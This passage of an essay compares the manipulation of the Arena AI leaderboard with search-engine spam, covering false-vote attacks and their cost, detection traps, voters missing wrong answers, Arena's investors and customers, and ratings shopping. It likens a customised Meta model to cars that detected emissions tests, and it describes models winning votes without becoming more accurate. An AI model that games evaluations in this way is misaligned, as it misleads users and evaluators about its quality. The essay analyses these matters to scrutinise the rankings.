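A spammer decides where each link points, but a voter on Arena has to judge whichever two models the software draws. Suppose Arena counts only 20 votes per account. If attackers could choose the models, the attack that needed 696 false votes would take 35 accounts. With random pairs from 129 models, the target appears in only one battle in 65, so the attack would take about 2,250 accounts. Attackers can reduce that number somewhat by also voting strategically in other models' battles.

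Hiding the models' names also keeps a false lead from reinforcing itself. When spam lifts a page to the top of the search results, people click on it and some link to it, which may keep it near the top after the spam has gone. Arena's voters do not know which answer comes from the first-ranked model, so its rank does not sway them, and a false lead shrinks as honest votes arrive. If the attacked model went from about 20,800 votes to 100,000, the 696 false votes would add only about a fifth as much to its win rate. Arena speeds this up by showing leading models more often. But a new model may have only a few weeks at the top before a newer one replaces it, and its developer can advertise the first place in the meantime.

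Arena could also use its control to set traps. An attacker usually recognises the target model by its style, so Arena could show a suspicious account a poor answer rewritten in that style. Honest voters would mostly reject the answer, while the attacker would vote for it. Google cannot run this test on a website, because it cannot make the site choose which of two pages to link to.

All this makes false votes harder to use than false links, but outsiders have to trust Arena's choices. Its April 2026 rules let it retire a model if, for example, several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones.

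### Mistakes that voters never notice

Someone who searches for a shop's opening hours and lands on a page of advertisements knows at once that the page is useless, and Google can record that they went back and tried another result. But a person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may get a clear, confident and wrong answer, vote for it and never find out. The accuracy of such an answer is what the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called a credence quality in 1973, one that a buyer cannot easily judge even after using the product. The Next Web (2026) made a similar point, that Arena's rankings depend on which answer people prefer rather than on whether it is correct.

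When voters miss mistakes, a leaderboard can understate the gap between two models. Suppose model A makes a mistake in 10% of its answers and model B in 20%. Voters reject an answer if they notice a mistake only in that one, and otherwise choose at random. If they notice every mistake, A wins 55% of its battles, a leaderboard lead of about 35 points. If they notice only a quarter of the mistakes, A wins 51.25%, a lead of 9 points. By comparison, in Arena's 2024 data, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 43 points. Collecting more votes would measure the 9-point lead more precisely but wouldn't increase it.

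Voters' difficulty in checking answers is the main reason leaderboards are harder to defend than search engines, but the difference is one of degree. Readers cannot easily check a medical page either, which is why Google instructed raters in its manual to consider who wrote it. People who ask Arena's models for computer code can often run it to see whether it works. But a voter who trusted a wrong answer about medicines has nothing to check it against, whereas an advertiser who suspected false clicks could compare them with sales and ask for a refund.

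### The companies that pay for the ranking

Before Google was a business, its founders predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers", in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving, which would have been awkward for a company that sold advertisements to phone makers. They had also noticed that a major search engine sold a large airline an expensive advertisement for searches of its name but did not return the airline's home page in the results.

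Brin and Page were most concerned about hidden bias. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower their competitors', and even experts would struggle to detect it. Two years before Google started selling advertisements, they concluded that there had to be a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm".

Arena has taken a similar path. LMSYS (2024) still described it as an open-source project by its own members and a Berkeley laboratory. In September 2025 the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed results, samples of user feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. According to The Next Web, the service's yearly revenue, projected from shorter periods, had reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so a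 customer that disliked its ranking could stop buying at once.

The company has raised $450 million in three rounds. The figures come from LMArena, SiliconANGLE (2026), Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026):

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
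| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

Some of these investors also own shares in companies whose models Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion funding round for Anthropic in March 2025.

Google also takes money from companies it ranks, but it has millions of advertisers, and losing almost any one of them would barely affect its revenue. Arena probably has far fewer customers. Sacra, an investment research firm, infers from the speed of Arena's growth that its early income came from a few large customers. Arena's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena is not the only leaderboard in this position. Sacra estimates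 that Design Arena was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly from the laboratories whose models it compares.

This income can matter even if Arena doesn't sell places on the leaderboard. Sacra notes that customers pay more as they use more battles, votes and prompts, so the strict limit on private versions that critics have asked for would probably cost Arena money. Angelopoulos has also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training. Arena is therefore paid to help improve the models it ranks.

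### Arena's defence, and what would count as evidence

Arena has repeatedly promised that money will not affect the ranking. LMArena wrote in its April 2025 company announcement that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider" and that the business depended on staying neutral. When it launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". The Latent Space notes call the public leaderboard a charity and say a developer cannot pay to add or remove a model. In its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use and that it was taking on this role.

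The commercial part of this defence is reasonable. Developers pay for Arena's evaluations partly because other people trust its rankings, so if Arena were caught favouring one customer, its service would be less valuable to all the others. Tuzhilin made a similar argument about Google and false clicks. But the fear of exposure prevents only bias that outsiders could discover, and although anyone can check Arena's formula, outsiders can't check which votes its filters removed.

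A conflict of interest is a reason to look for bias, but finding the bias takes a separate investigation. Edelman and Lai (2016) investigated search in *Design of Search Engine Services*. Google had shown a prominent box for its own flight search service to some people but not to others who made similar searches, so the study could compare clicks with and without the box. The box raised clicks on paid listings by more than half and reduced clicks on unpaid ones by about the same number. This is strong evidence that the design moved traffic towards advertisers, though it does not establish that Google chose the design for that reason.

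Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of Arena. A researcher could compare how a model was treated before and after its developer became a customer, or check whether the filters remove more votes against customers' models than against other models. Both tests would require records that Arena keeps private. If most of the leading developers are customers, a bias towards customers might also be hard to see at the top of the leaderboard, and small laboratories would be the most likely to lose out.

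Singh and colleagues documented unequal sampling and private testing using records they collected from the live site between January and March 2025, at least five months before Arena began selling AI Evaluations. Their findings are therefore not evidence that Arena favours paying customers, though it may have had other reasons to please large developers then, such as access to their newest models.

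### When gaming a ranking improves it

Berman and Katona (2013) show in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* that manipulation can improve a search ranking, even if it does nothing to improve the sites themselves. The comparison with search usually assumes instead that manipulation makes a ranking worse.

In their model, two sites compete for the top unpaid result. The search engine cannot observe a site's quality directly, so it gives the site a score

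s = q + αe + ε

Here q is the site's quality, e is its effort at manipulation, α is how well manipulation works and ε is random error. Effort costs e²/2. If ranking first is worth v to a site, its expected profit is

v × P(ranks first) − e²/2

An earlier version of the paper, *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings* (Berman and Katona, 2010), compares search engine optimization to an auction in which every bidder pays but only one wins. The better site has a head start but can still lose because of random error.

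Each site adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it is likely to bring in. The site with more to gain therefore tries harder. Suppose the better site leads by 1 point in quality, each site's error is equally likely to be anything from −1 to +1, and α is 1. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Value of first place (better site, worse site) | Effort (better, worse) | Average lead in score | Better site ranks first |
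|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation possible | 0, 0 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 3, 1 | 0.50, 0.17 | 1.33 | 94.4% |
| 2, 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 1, 3 | 0.50, 1.50 | 0 | 50% |

If the better site gains more from visitors, its extra effort corrects some of the search engine's errors. If both gain equally, their efforts cancel out and both waste money. If the worse site gains more from visitors, as it might by deceiving them, manipulation makes the ranking worse.

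Adding paid links changes the result. If people can easily try a second link and both sites can afford to advertise, anyone who finds the worse site in the unpaid results will then click on the advertisement and find the better one. The worse site gains nothing from first place, so it doesn't try to manipulate the ranking. The better site still wants first place to avoid paying for the click. Manipulation then improves the unpaid results even when worse sites earn more per visitor, but it reduces the search engine's advertising income. Berman and Katona suggest that this loss may explain why search engines oppose manipulation so strongly.

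For AI models, the first condition is that developers of better models gain more from a high rank. This is plausible for ordinary sales, because customers who try a good model are more likely to stay. But a developer whose model has disappointed people may need a high rank more urgently, to reassure investors or its own management. Meta privately tested more models than any other developer in Singh and colleagues' count, yet the Llama 4 Maverick it released was only 15th on Epoch AI's index of ability. This single case runs against the condition. The cost of effort also differs between developers, whereas in the search model it is the same for both sites. A large company can afford to test more private versions than a small laboratory with an equally good model.

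The result with advertising also requires people to recognise quality when they see it. An individual can easily try a second chatbot, and most people can tell which one writes the better birthday poem. They are much less able to tell which gives safer medical advice, so a weak model could keep users who chose it because of an undeserved rank. Switching is also harder for a business that has built software around one model.

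The model also covers only a single round of competition between two sites, and it assumes that people search rationally. It treats effort as pure manipulation, whereas training a chatbot to please voters changes the chatbot itself, for better or worse. A chatbot can win more votes without becoming more accurate, although Arena wrote in its reply to Singh and colleagues that any sizeable gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements".

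Berman and Katona also found that a search engine benefits most from fighting manipulation when it already measures quality well. When it measures quality poorly, the effort better sites put into raising their rank may be useful information. Arena's top scores are so close that its ranking contains a lot of error, but tolerating manipulation there would help only if the better developers also tried hardest, and nobody has measured whether they do.

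### Is search the wrong comparison?

A critic could reject the comparison with search altogether because it draws attention to attacks by strangers and away from the relationship between Arena and the companies it ranks. The best-documented problems on Arena are private testing, unequal sampling and Meta's customised model. All three involved named companies dealing with an organiser that knew who they were, and none needed the anonymous identities that made search spam possible. False votes are the closest match to link farms and click fraud, but no one has publicly confirmed a case in which they changed a model's rank.

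Credit ratings may be a better guide to that relationship. Since the early 1970s, companies that issue bonds have paid agencies such as Moody's to rate those bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one with the most favourable answer. This practice, called ratings shopping, inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest, because the issuer picks the agency whose error favours it most. Private testing inflates leaderboard scores in the same way. Meta's customised model is a close parallel to the Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

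The critic also questions the evidence, because much of what outsiders know about search spam comes from Google, which chose what to publish and had reasons to look successful. A defence that worked for Google, with its secret formula and enormous resources, may not work for a much smaller company that publishes its formula.

These are good reasons not to treat a developer like an anonymous spammer, but they apply much less to voters. A developer has to win over anonymous voters who judge an answer partly by its headings. Bond issuers do not have to do this, but website owners have done something close to it since the 1990s.
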